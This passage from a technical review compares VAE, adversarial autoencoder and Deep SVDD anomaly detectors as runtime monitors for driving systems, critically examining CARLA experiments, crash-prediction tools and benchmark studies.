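The detector missed the 11 episodes apparently because the decoder can reconstruct a car at an unfamiliar distance. A car 30 metres away looks like a car at 14 metres, only smaller. Saliency weighting makes errors in reconstructing the car count for more than errors elsewhere in the image. With this weighting, the detector missed only two episodes and responded sooner to the double-size vehicle.

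Cai and colleagues conclude that saliency weighting makes detection more robust. But they used the same alarm settings for both scores, and lowering an alarm threshold would also reduce misses and add false alarms. They report no false-alarm rate for the model trained without the middle distances, so it is unclear whether the weighting improved the ranking of episodes or only made the detector more sensitive. With 50 episodes, the difference between 11 misses and two is unlikely to be chance, but that between no false alarms and three could be.

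The rain test was relatively easy. Training images had rain at up to 20% of the simulator's maximum, and the unfamiliar episodes had 30% to 100%, so there were no borderline cases. The test's result should not be compared directly with results from tests in which the rain increases gradually.

### Copies as inputs to Deep SVDD

In the airport test from Boeing, a label-aware VAE produced several copies of each image, and Deep SVDD scored each copy by its distance from the centre. A martingale then combined the resulting p-values.

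The training set contained 23,403 images of aeroplanes and ground vehicles, and another 5,841 were used for calibration. The test set had 3,249 images of these known classes and 1,135 of people, the unknown class. Koutsoukos reports an AUROC of about 0.85. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 90% of the images of people would also flag about 43% of the known images. At an airport, that would be too many false alarms for the detector to be useful on single images.

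The design also loses information before the final score, because Deep SVDD receives only the VAE's copies. If the VAE turns a person into something that resembles a vehicle, the difference between the person and the copy is lost. The slides do not compare the combination with the VAE or Deep SVDD alone, so it is unclear whether this loss outweighs the benefit of having several scores.

### Adversarial images

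In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) attacked the braking system by changing each pixel value by 0.02 in the direction that brought the estimated distance closer to 100 metres. In one episode the error reached almost 20 metres and the car crashed.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the changes add only about $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ to the squared error of each value, which a detector would hardly register unless the reconstruction changed too. In this early version, the distance estimator and the VAE's encoder share their convolutional layers and train together, so an attack on the estimate also changes the code. An attacked image of a nearby car gets a code from the region of distant cars, the decoder reconstructs a distant car, and the reconstruction error becomes large.

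The detector made no errors on 100 normal and 100 attacked episodes at any of six settings. The average delay ranged from one to nine frames, or 0.05 to 0.45 seconds. Frames were 50 milliseconds apart. Ten copies took 38 milliseconds, but twenty took 76, so two of the six settings were too slow to run on every frame.

The 2022 version may not detect the same attack as reliably. Its predictor is a separate network, so input changes chosen to mislead the predictor do not necessarily change the encoder's code. Keeping the component separate makes the detector easier to add to an existing system, but it removes the link that exposed the attack in the 2020 version.

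The attacker in this test also knew nothing about the detector. It could change every pixel directly, which Cai and colleagues concede may be impossible in the physical world. An attacker who knew the detector could search for changes that mislead the distance estimate while keeping the reconstruction error low. Cai and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, along with a comparison against other detectors to measure the benefit of including the output.

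## Two driving tests of the variational autoencoder and Deep SVDD

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos compared the VAE and Deep SVDD in two tests in the driving simulator CARLA. In the first test, a car had to brake for a stationary vehicle while the rain grew heavier. In the second, black lines painted on the road misled the network driving the car. Both detectors made almost no errors. The VAE did much worse in later tests on more varied driving data.

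### The simulated emergency brake

Each run starts with the car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h and the stationary vehicle about 100 m ahead. A network estimates the distance from the camera image 20 times a second, and a controller uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the controller by trial and error over 1,000 practice runs, rewarding it for stopping 1 to 3 m short of the vehicle. In one normal run, the car started at 26.9 m/s (96.8 km/h) and stopped 1.98 m short of the vehicle after seven seconds.

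The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100. It varied between 0 and 20 in the 8,160 images used to train the distance network and both detectors, and in the 2,040 calibration images. Rain changed only the images and did not make the road slippery, so it could cause a crash only by making the distance network's estimates wrong.

The test consisted of 200 runs. Each began with a rain level between 0 and 10. The rain started to increase after 10 to 30 frames, by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, and levelled off after 90 to 110 frames. In 108 runs it stayed below 20, so any alarm was false. In the other 92 it passed 20, and the detection delay is the number of frames from that moment to the alarm.

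The two detectors had similar convolutional layers. The VAE compressed each image to 1,024 numbers, and Deep SVDD mapped it to 1,568. Cai and Koutsoukos advise against bounded activation functions, but their Deep SVDD network used exponential linear units. Its results show that it did not collapse.

### Errors and delays

In the table, $N$ is the number of copies the VAE makes of each frame, or the number of recent frames in Deep SVDD's window. Cai and Koutsoukos report two alarm settings for each $N$. Neither detector missed any of the 92 rainy runs at any setting.

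| $N$ | Setting | VAE false alarms | VAE delay (frames) | Deep SVDD false alarms | Deep SVDD delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Faster | 2 | 17.91 | 2 | 15.12 |
| 5 | Slower | 0 | 19.84 | 1 | 20.85 |
| 10 | Faster | 0 | 18.65 | 1 | 14.38 |
| 10 | Slower | 0 | 19.30 | 0 | 17.78 |
| 20 | Faster | 2 | 17.63 | 1 | 12.02 |
| 20 | Slower | 0 | 18.46 | 0 | 13.29 |

With $N = 10$, neither detector made any errors, and Deep SVDD was less than one frame faster than the VAE. With $N = 20$, it was five frames faster.

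A longer window lets weaker evidence add up, so it does not necessarily slow Deep SVDD down. With a window of ten, all the p-values have to be about 0.02 to reach the threshold of 14. With a window of 20, p-values of about 0.05 are enough to reach the threshold of 17, so the detector can respond to milder rain. The VAE gains little from extra copies, probably because they all come from the same frame.

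At 26.9 m/s, the car travels about 25 m during the VAE's delay of 18.65 frames. During Deep SVDD's delay, it travels 24 m with $N = 10$ and 18 m with $N = 20$. These distances are upper estimates because the car is usually braking by then.

Whether the alarm comes early enough depends on when the rain passes 20. In the rainy run that Cai and Koutsoukos plot, it did so after two seconds. A car that brakes evenly, as in the normal run, would then be about 51 m from the vehicle. With the VAE's delay, the alarm would come when the car was about 35 m away and moving at 15.6 m/s. Braking hard from that speed, at 8 m/s², takes about 15 m, so a driver would have to react within 1.3 seconds. A car that had already misjudged the distance would be going faster and have less room.

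Much of the delay comes from the gradual increase in rain. The rain setting rises by 2 to 9 points in 18.65 frames, so a typical alarm comes at a setting of 22 to 29, where the images still look much like the training data. A sudden downpour could raise an alarm sooner, in as few as five frames for the VAE with $N = 10$.

### Run times

Deep SVDD takes about 2.2 ms per frame regardless of window size, because it scores only the newest frame. The VAE takes 19 ms for five copies, 37 ms for ten and 75 ms for twenty. The distance network takes 3.9 ms.

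Cai and Koutsoukos describe both methods as real-time, with run times similar to those of the driving networks. This is true of Deep SVDD, but ten VAE copies take almost ten times as long as the distance estimate, and twenty take longer than the 50 ms between frames. With twenty copies, the detector could process at most two of every three frames, even on their desktop computer with a fast graphics card. The delays in the table are measured in simulated frames, so they do not reflect this limitation.

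The VAE could probably be faster. Its run time is almost exactly proportional to the number of copies, which suggests that the program ran the whole network for each copy. The encoder only needs to run once per frame, and a graphics card can decode several codes in parallel.

### What zero errors in 108 runs can establish

With no false alarms in 108 independent runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% per run at 95% confidence. At that rate, a driver who braked like this 20 times a day would get a false alarm about every other day. The corresponding limit for missed detections is 3.2%. The normal runs lasted about seven seconds each, which adds up to less than 13 minutes of driving.

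The threshold selection also weakens the result. Cai and Koutsoukos used "a simple search" for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, and they do not describe separate runs for it. If they searched on the 200 test runs, the absence of errors is partly due to the selection. For example, suppose they set the threshold at the highest value reached in 108 normal runs. The table would show no false alarms, but a new normal run would still exceed the threshold with an average probability of 1 in 109.

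The few false alarms also support the objection that neighbouring frames are too similar to count as separate evidence. With $N = 20$ and a threshold of 16, Deep SVDD raised a false alarm in one normal run. If the p-values had been independent and uniform, the expected number of frames above this threshold would have been at most 0.002 across all 108 runs.

It is also unclear how Cai and Koutsoukos treated an alarm raised before the rain had passed 20 in one of the 92 rainy runs, because they count false alarms only among the 108 normal runs.

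### Lines painted on the road

The second test used a network that comes with CARLA and turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. It was trained on 14 hours of human driving. Other researchers had found that two black lines painted across the road could make the car follow a path the attacker chose. Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 105 such attacks on a car turning right, varying the positions and angles of the lines. The car crashed in 69 of them.

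Both detectors had learned from images without painted lines. Cai and Koutsoukos report that their approach detected the attack in all 105 episodes, but they report no test on normal episodes, and a detector that always raised an alarm would have had the same score.

Some of the alarms may have been false. The detectors had only 506 training images and 127 calibration images, from two kinds of weather. Cai and Koutsoukos also split the images at random, so near-identical frames from one drive could end up in both sets. The calibration scores would then be too low, and normal images from a new drive could look anomalous.

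In the 36 episodes without a crash, the detector correctly recognised an unusual image, but the car needed no intervention. The lines are equally unfamiliar whether or not they mislead the driving network, so a detector that evaluates only the image has little basis for telling harmful attacks from harmless ones. Cai and Koutsoukos leave this problem open. Even a well-trained network also makes some errors on ordinary inputs, which such a detector has little basis for flagging.

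### A second comparison in CARLA

Ramakrishna and colleagues included Deep SVDD and a VAE with reconstruction error as baselines for their latent-space detector. They ran each detector 20 times on every test scene, using a single processor core to imitate the limited computer in a small vehicle.

| Measure | Deep SVDD | VAE, reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Time per frame | 41 ms | 53 ms |
| Detection delay | 11 frames | 13 frames |
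| Memory | 3.2 GB | 3.6 GB |

Deep SVDD again ran faster, but only by a factor of 1.3, down from 17. Most of the earlier gap came from making ten copies, since a single copy took less than 4 ms. The delays differed by about 0.15 seconds at 13 frames a second. The simulated car moved at 0.5 m/s, so it travelled only half a metre during the longer delay.

This comparison gives less information about accuracy, because each baseline had learned about either rain or brightness and so detected little when the other changed. The results do not show which of the two models is better at recognising unfamiliar images in general.

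### Fog, snow and night

Kaur and colleagues tested the VAE method of Cai and Koutsoukos against CODiT, their detector for windows of 16 frames. They recorded drives in clear daylight in CARLA, 20 for training, 13 for calibration and 27 for testing. They then used image-editing software to add gradually intensifying weather or darkness to the test drives. The table shows AUROCs.

| Condition | VAE, reconstruction error | β-VAE, latent KL distance | VAE on image motion | CODiT |
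|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.520 | 0.410 | 0.861 | 0.997 |
| Snow | 0.532 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Night | 0.509 | 0.956 | 0.751 | 0.989 |

The VAE method, which had made no errors in some settings of the braking test, was barely better than guessing. With a threshold that let at least 90% of normal windows pass, it caught 2% of foggy windows, 2% of night windows and no snowy ones. When it did raise an alarm, it took an average of 33 windows in fog and 73 at night, compared with 0 and 1.4 for CODiT.

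Darkness and fog may make images easier for the VAE to copy. If darkness halves every pixel value and the decoder's copy changes in proportion, the squared error falls to a quarter. Fog hides edges, which a VAE tends to reproduce badly. Neither effect explains the failure in snow, which adds fine detail.

A more general explanation is that the braking test had very uniform scenery. Every run showed a similar approach to a stationary vehicle, so rain was the main change. On more varied drives, the error also depends on the buildings and trees in view, and these differences can hide the effect of the weather. In addition, the comparison comes from the developers of a competing detector, who may have tuned the VAE less carefully than their own method.

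A looser alarm threshold would not raise these AUROCs, but a different score or input might. The β-VAE, scored in its latent space, detected snow and night well but performed below chance in fog. The third detector in the table is a VAE that receives optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the image between frames. Feng and colleagues developed it in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) and adapted one version for small onboard computers.

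*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) cites an experiment in CARLA in which likelihood regret and SSD, a method that learns its features without labels, both worked better than a VAE.

Kaur and colleagues also simulated a frozen camera. The VAE and β-VAE methods both did poorly, as expected of detectors that score each frame separately. On real recordings of skidding cars, CODiT reached an AUROC of 0.908 when it combined five p-values.

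### Predicting crashes

The tests so far counted an alarm as correct if the input was unfamiliar. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) instead tests whether reconstruction error can predict that a car will crash or leave the road. Its tool, SelfOracle, averages the error over recent frames and raises an alarm when the average is above a threshold.

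The threshold comes from a gamma distribution fitted to the errors on normal images, whereas conformal methods would rank the scores. For one dataset, the fitted shape was 15 and the rate was 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. Only 1% of this distribution lies above 0.065, so this would be the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. A fitted curve can give thresholds for events rarer than any in the calibration data, but only if its upper tail has the right shape.

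The test covered three steering networks on three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator. Each network drove each track once in normal conditions and seven times with darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination, which made 72 simulations. An alarm counted as correct only if it came at least 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before the crash. The table shows the results for two target false-alarm rates.

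| Detector | Target rate | Crashes predicted | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| VAE | 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 60% | 5.3% | 0.2% |

In Stocco and colleagues' results, the setting that predicted 77% of crashes had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, but their introduction pairs the 77% with a rate of 1% in normal driving. The rates apply to windows of about three seconds, so 4.6% means roughly one false alarm every 65 seconds. The stricter setting gives one about every 25 minutes, but it misses 44% of crashes.

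The false-alarm rate was much higher in altered conditions than in normal ones. Even at the stricter setting, the VAE raised 294 correct alarms and 619 false ones in altered conditions. Many of the false alarms probably came from images that were unfamiliar but did not make the car crash, like the 36 harmless attacks in the painted-line test. Some of them would have counted as correct in the braking test.

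The simple autoencoder, which has a single hidden layer, did about as well as the VAE, so the VAE's probabilistic code brought little benefit in this test. The results for a third network, which predicted each frame from earlier ones, show how much the threshold matters. Its AUROC was 0.915, close to the VAE's 0.924, but at the 5% setting it predicted only 10% of crashes. It also raised no false alarms in normal driving, so the threshold derived from the gamma distribution was evidently far too high.

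Stocco and colleagues found that predictions remained fairly good up to six seconds before a crash. They caution that this may be because the simulated weather worsened gradually, which gave the detector signs of trouble long before the car left the road. A sudden hazard, such as a child running into the street, would not give the detector such early signs.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also points out that SelfOracle is connected to the driving network only through their shared training data, so it has no information about how that network responds to an image. The later tool ThirdEye instead uses the driving network's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that influence the network's output, and treats unusual maps as a warning.

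### Real street scenes

Photographs of real streets are harder still, because each contains many objects and the unfamiliar one may be small. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (Habib, Cho and colleagues, 2023) tested GANomaly on photographs from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset. GANomaly differs from an AAE but relies on the same assumption, that a network trained on normal images will copy unfamiliar objects badly.

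Habib and colleagues trained GANomaly on 6,239 images without riders, trains, motorcycles or bicycles, then tested it on 902 images without these objects and 957 with them. GANomaly scores an image by comparing its code with the code of its copy, and it flagged about half of each group. A variant that used the same encoder for both codes flagged only three of the 957 anomalous images. The network had learned to copy street scenes so well that it also reproduced a motorcycle without visible distortion.

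A third result, an accuracy of 96.3%, is not evidence that the detector works, because Habib and colleagues rescaled the scores of normal and anomalous images separately, using each group's minimum and maximum. In operation, this would require knowing whether an image was anomalous before rescaling its score. They also conclude that the method failed on these scenes.

The labels made the task needlessly hard. Some images were labelled anomalous because of a train that was not visible, and other trains looked much like buildings. Even a better detector would miss some of these images, so a fair test needs anomalies that a person can see.

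## How the three compare on standard anomaly-detection benchmarks

The driving tests differ in scenery, weather and alarm settings, so it is hard to tell how much the model itself affects the results. Standard benchmarks are less like a monitor's task, but they let researchers run dozens of detectors on the same data under the same conditions. On these benchmarks, the VAE and the AAE usually rank close together. Deep SVDD does badly on tabular data, and its results on images depend heavily on how researchers choose its settings.

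### One class against the rest

Most image benchmarks for anomaly detection began as classification datasets. Researchers pick one class as normal, train a detector on that class alone and test it on images of all classes. They repeat this with each class in turn and average the AUROCs. On CIFAR-10, for example, a detector trains on 5,000 photographs of ships and then has to give 1,000 new photographs of ships lower anomaly scores than 9,000 photographs from the other nine classes.

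An and Cho trained their VAE on nine digits and treated the remaining digit as the anomaly. The VAE failed when the anomaly was 1, because it could reconstruct a 1 from the strokes of other digits. Hojjati and Armanfard report a score of 0.999 for a VAE when 1 is instead the only normal class. A network trained only on 1s learns few of the strokes needed to reconstruct a digit such as 8.

A monitor's task is closer to An and Cho's version. The normal data from a car's camera contain roads, vehicles, signs and trees, so the network has to learn to copy many different things, and an anomaly may consist of familiar parts. The plain VAE that Cai and colleagues trained on six digits scored 0.723 on the other four, while the VAEs in Hojjati and Armanfard's comparison, each trained on a single digit, averaged 0.969. The networks differed, but one-class results probably overstate how well a detector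 would work as a monitor.

In MVTec AD, the set of product photographs used for defect detection, normal and anomalous images show the same product, and the anomaly may be a scratch that covers a small part of the image. Ruff and colleagues call a cut in a carpet a low-level sensory anomaly and an object from a foreign class a semantic one. Detecting semantic anomalies requires features that describe what the object is, which are hard to learn without labels. A car's monitor needs to detect both types, since dirt on the lens is a sensory anomaly and an unfamiliar animal on the road is a semantic one.

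### Forty tables and six image datasets under one procedure

Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) give the fullest comparison of the three models in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*. They used six image datasets and 40 tabular datasets with 3 to 649 columns, on subjects from breast cancer to network intrusion. Most of the tabular datasets were originally classification datasets. From these, they kept only anomalies that an earlier rating scheme classed as easy or medium, because harder ones did not differ clearly from the normal data.

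The training set contained 60% of the normal examples and no anomalies. The validation and test sets each contained 20% of the normal examples and half of the anomalies. The anomalies in the validation set were used to help choose each detector's settings.

For each model and dataset, they trained the model with 100 combinations of settings drawn at random from a fixed grid. For the autoencoders, the grid covered code sizes from 8 to 256 numbers, the width and number of layers, the learning rate and the activation function. The AAE's grid also covered the depth of the discriminator and the weight of its output in the anomaly score. Deep SVDD's grid covered both of its objectives and four values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 0.99. They dropped any combination that took more than 24 hours to train. In total, they trained 1.36 million models, and training alone took 9,619 days of processor time.

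The table shows each model's average rank across datasets, where 1 is best. The comparison included 24 detectors on tabular data and 12 on images. The second criterion is the share of anomalies caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Data | Criterion | AAE | VAE | Deep SVDD | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | AUROC | 6.9 | 6.5 | 16.2 | One-class SVM, 2.9 |
| Tables | Caught at 5% | 7.0 | 8.4 | 16.1 | One-class SVM, 3.2 |
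| Images, "statistical" anomalies | AUROC | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 | Wasserstein autoencoder, 2.9 |
| Images, "statistical" anomalies | Caught at 5% | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 | VAE and Wasserstein autoencoder, 3.8 |
| Images, "semantic" anomalies | AUROC | 5.0 | 3.8 | 6.2 | Feature-matching GAN, 2.4 |
| Images, "semantic" anomalies | Caught at 5% | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | Feature-matching GAN, 2.6 |

The Wasserstein autoencoder is closely related to the AAE. The version in this study compares the codes with samples from the prior using a fixed formula instead of a discriminator. The feature-matching GAN has a generator that turns random codes into images and a discriminator that compares them with real images.

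The VAE's lead over the AAE is too small to mean much. Škvára and colleagues calculate that the one-class SVM's lead of 3.6 places over the VAE on tables would become statistically significant only with 51 more datasets. The difference needed for significance shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, so with 40 tables it must be about

$$3.6 \times \sqrt{91/40} \approx 5.4 \text{ places}.$$

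On AUROC, the AAE and the VAE are 0.4 places apart, and Deep SVDD is more than nine places behind both. Performance at a 5% false-alarm rate is more relevant to a monitor than AUROC, and on that measure the AAE is 1.4 places ahead of the VAE. Neither gap between the AAE and the VAE is significant.

Deep SVDD did poorly on tables overall, but not on every one. On Multiple Features, which describes handwritten numerals by 649 measurements, its AUROC was 0.74, against 0.99 for the AAE and 0.98 for the VAE. On a mammography table with six columns it scored 0.91, slightly above the 0.89 of both autoencoders. Škvára and colleagues note that Deep SVDD was mainly meant for images. They also tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. This improved Deep SVDD on 26 tables and made it worse on six, but Deep SVDD's average rank stayed at 16.2 because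 other detectors improved too.

### Foreign objects, distortions and blue sky

Škvára and colleagues inspected the images in each dataset and classified the anomalies as statistical or semantic. They call the anomalies statistical in handwritten digits, clothing, MVTec AD and MNIST-C (distorted copies of digits), where the normal images are consistent and the anomalies differ clearly from them. They call the anomalies semantic in CIFAR-10 and the photographed house numbers, because these images have strong backgrounds that have little to do with the class. Under Ruff and colleagues' definition, a handwritten digit from a class other than the normal one is also a semantic anomaly, so results under the same label in different papers may not describe the same task.

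On the "statistical" image datasets, the three models had similar average ranks, but Deep SVDD was better at recognising foreign classes than distortions or defects. On MNIST-C, its average rank was 6.6, against 2.9 for the VAE and 4.1 for the AAE. On photographs of wood with and without defects, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.56, while the VAE and the AAE both had 0.77. Rain, dirt and sensor noise are more like distortions than foreign classes, so these results favour the autoencoders for detecting them.

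Image preparation can also strongly affect a result. Škvára and colleagues shrank the wood images from 1,024 to 128 pixels on each side to save computing time. Each pixel then replaces 64 original ones, so a fine scratch can disappear before the images reach any detector.

On the "semantic" datasets, all three models did poorly even when their settings were chosen using labelled anomalies. The average AUROC was 0.62 for the AAE and 0.64 for the VAE and Deep SVDD. To show what such a score can mean, Škvára and colleagues built a detector that counts blue pixels and treats images with many of them as normal. With aeroplanes as the normal class, it scored 0.68, the same as the VAE, so the VAE may have learned little about aeroplanes beyond the sky around them.

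The feature-matching GAN averaged 0.73 on these datasets. Škvára and colleagues suspect that with so many labelled anomalies in the validation set, choosing the settings becomes a form of supervised training. Choosing among 100 trained networks then partly fits the detector to the labels, as adjusting weights does in a classifier.

### Choosing settings without labelled anomalies

Most projects could collect far fewer than half of all available anomalies for validation, so Škvára and colleagues repeated the selection with only normal validation data. For each neural network, they took the trained version that gave the lowest anomaly scores to normal validation examples. For the classical methods, they used standard settings from the literature.

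| Data | Measure | Selection | AAE | VAE | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Average rank | With anomalies | 6.9 | 6.5 | 16.2 |
| Tables | Average rank | Without | 12.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Images, "statistical" | Average AUROC | With anomalies | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Images, "statistical" | Average AUROC | Without | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Images, "semantic" | Average AUROC | With anomalies | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
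| Images, "semantic" | Average AUROC | Without | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Deep SVDD's fall from 0.88 to 0.65 is the largest of the three, and the selection rule probably explains much of it. Reconstruction errors can be compared across networks because each network sums errors over the same pixels of the same images, but Deep SVDD's squared distances have no common scale. A network with 256 outputs sums 32 times as many squared differences as one with 8, so its score is 32 times higher at the same typical error per output. A collapsed network detects nothing but has the lowest scores, so choosing the lowest score can select it.

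The results for the feature-matching GAN fit this explanation. Without anomalies for validation, its AUROC was 0.50 for almost every normal class and distortion, the value a detector gets by giving every image the same score. Deep SVDD's failures were less uniform. On MNIST-C images in which only the outlines of the digits remain, its AUROC was 0.08, so it usually placed the outlines closer to the centre than ordinary digits. On Statlog Segment, a table of measurements from image regions, its AUROC was 0.19, while the VAE's was 0.88.

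On the "semantic" images, Deep SVDD's average rank improved from 6.2 when selection used anomalies to 3.4 when it did not, the best of all 12 detectors. Its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.59, which is too low to be of much use, but its rank improved because the other detectors' AUROCs fell more. With automobiles as the normal class, for example, the VAE's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.36 and the AAE's from 0.43 to 0.35, while Deep SVDD's stayed at 0.67.

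As Škvára and colleagues reduced the number of labelled anomalies available for model selection, many detectors ended up performing worse than they had with normal data alone. The one-class SVM was affected most, and the VAE was affected to some extent. The Wasserstein autoencoder and the nearest-neighbour method declined more slowly.

The likely reason is luck. If a validation set contains five anomalies and a detector's true AUROC is 0.8, the measured value has a standard error of about 0.1. An engineer who takes the best of 100 settings will often pick one that happened to suit those five anomalies. For small numbers of anomalies, Škvára and colleagues instead judged settings by the share of true anomalies among the highest-scoring examples, which has the same problem. In the MVTec sets, the smallest portions contained too few images to distinguish the settings, and they acknowledge that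 the choice was then arbitrary.

For a driving monitor, this suggests choosing Deep SVDD's settings with a known condition, such as fog, that engineers leave out of training. They need many independent examples of that condition, and a different one for the final test, because the settings will be tuned to fog. The VAE is the safer choice when no such condition is available, because its average AUROC on the "statistical" images dropped by only 0.03 when its settings were chosen without anomalies.

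### Which versions of the autoencoders did best

Škvára and colleagues also compared scores and decoders within the autoencoder family, using tabular data and with anomalies available for model selection. Decoders that predicted a separate variance for each value ranked better than those with one shared variance. Rybkin and colleagues found the opposite for image generation. Škvára and colleagues did not try separate variances on images because of the computing time.

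The reconstruction probability, averaged over 100 codes from the encoder's distribution, almost always ranked better than the error of a single copy from the mean code. This supports An and Cho's proposal better than their own experiment did, because here only the score changes, not the model. But with separate variances, the average prediction time rose from 0.15 to 18.5 seconds per table. A hundredfold increase would probably make a monitor exceed a limit of 50 milliseconds per image.

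The negative bound did not do well, and neither did the combined density that Pidhorskyi and colleagues developed for the AAE. The density was also the slowest score to compute, at 57 seconds per table. It had done well on digits, so how well it works may depend on the data.

The AAE's discriminator output was about as good an anomaly score as the averaged reconstruction probability. This is better than one would expect, since the discriminator was trained without anomalies. However, the settings were chosen partly by using labelled anomalies, which may have excluded versions in which the discriminator's output was useless.

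Wang and colleagues proposed the adVAE to stop decoders from reconstructing anomalies too well, but on tabular data it ranked worse than the ordinary VAE (13.4 compared with 6.5). Škvára and colleagues could not explain this result. The published adVAE code lacked the training loop and the loss functions, so they wrote those parts themselves from the paper's description. The poor rank may therefore be due to either the method or their reimplementation.

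### The one-class results

Hojjati and Armanfard tested the VAE and Deep SVDD, but not the AAE, when they introduced DASVDD. The table gives both methods' average AUROCs. In the speech data, American English recordings are normal and other accents are anomalies. The diabetes data describe patients by eight measurements.

| Data | One-class SVM | VAE | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.948 |
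| Clothing | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.648 | 0.581 | 0.648 |
| Speech | 0.492 | 0.621 | 0.583 |
| Diabetes | 0.560 | 0.610 | 0.552 |

The VAE outperforms Deep SVDD on every benchmark except photographs. The one-class SVM, which uses no neural network, outperforms both on clothing and matches Deep SVDD on photographs.

These AUROC figures make the detectors look better than they would perform in operation. If normal and anomalous scores follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.969 corresponds to catching about 62% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On photographs, the VAE's 0.581 corresponds to catching about 2% and Deep SVDD's 0.648 to about 4%, too few for either to be useful in practice.

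The one-class SVM could probably have done even better. Hojjati and Armanfard used its default Gaussian kernel with $\nu = 0.5$. When Škvára and colleagues fixed these settings on their tabular datasets and tuned only the kernel's width, the method's average rank worsened from 2.9 to 8.1, its average AUROC dropped by 0.06, and the VAE moved into first place. With the kernel unrestricted, a sigmoid kernel had worked best on 23 of the 40 datasets and the Gaussian kernel on only 13. Many papers report that a new neural network beats the one-class SVM, and the default kernel may explain some of these results.

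### Where papers disagree about the same model

The two studies share three image datasets, and for some classes they report very different AUROCs for the same model. In the table, "with" and "without" show whether Škvára and colleagues used labelled anomalies to choose the settings, and "H&A" means Hojjati and Armanfard.

| Normal class | VAE, with | VAE, without | VAE, H&A | Deep SVDD, with | Deep SVDD, without | Deep SVDD, H&A |
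|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Sandal | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coat | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Deer | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Automobile | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On all three kinds of clothing, Deep SVDD does better than the VAE with labelled anomalies and worse without them. Hojjati and Armanfard's Deep SVDD results on clothing are much closer to those without labelled anomalies. This makes sense, because they ran the published code with the published settings and did not search for better ones.

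On photographs, the results may instead differ because of how the two studies handled contrast. Between the studies, the VAE's AUROC for deer drops from at least 0.70 to 0.39, while its AUROC for automobiles rises from 0.36 to 0.66 if neither study uses labelled anomalies. Hojjati and Armanfard applied global contrast normalisation, which gives every photograph the same overall contrast, but Škvára and colleagues did not.

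Without normalisation, a low-contrast picture is easy to reconstruct and gets a low anomaly score whatever it shows. This helps detection if the normal class consists of low-contrast pictures and harms it if the normal class consists of high-contrast ones. Normalisation increases the contrast of the low-contrast pictures, which amplifies noise and fine texture that a VAE reconstructs badly. If the deer photographs have less contrast than most others, this would explain why their scores go from low to high. A single preprocessing step can then determine whether the detector works, which matters for a car's camera because it often produces low-contrast pictures in fog or at dusk.

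The networks and stopping rules also differed. Škvára and colleagues used convolutional layers on all images and stopped training the VAE and the AAE once the loss on normal validation data had not improved for 200 batches. Hojjati and Armanfard used fully connected layers for their own model and trained it for 300 passes through the data. The choice of split mattered much less. In trial runs with five random splits of the larger image sets, the VAE's average AUROC varied by at most 0.02.

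Hojjati and Armanfard report averages for Deep SVDD of 0.948 on digits and 0.648 on photographs, identical to those in the 2018 paper that introduced the method. They ran code only where no published result existed, so they evidently took these two numbers from that paper. Their table therefore does not confirm the 2018 results, and the inventors of Deep SVDD themselves obtained lower ones in 2019.

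Tuning on test data also distorts the comparison, and it favoured kernel SVDD in the 2018 and 2019 papers. The study by Škvára and colleagues is more trustworthy on this point because the anomalies used to choose the settings are kept out of the test set. However, they come from the same classes as the test anomalies, whereas a monitor faces kinds of anomalies that its settings were not chosen for.

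### On tables in 2025

Newer methods have overtaken the three on tabular data. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 45 detectors, all trained on normal data only, on the 47 datasets in the ADBench collection in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*. The paper's own method, TCCM, had the best average rank by AUROC, 5.7, followed by a detector based on diffusion models and one based on graph neural networks. Kernel density estimation, a classical method that adds up a new example's similarity to every training example, came fourth. The VAE, the AAE and Deep SVDD are not among these four.

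TCCM is simpler than its name, Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching, suggests. A small network $f$ receives an input $x$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and learns to output $-x$ for normal data at every time. The anomaly score is the length of the error,

$$\lVert f(x, t) + x \rVert,$$

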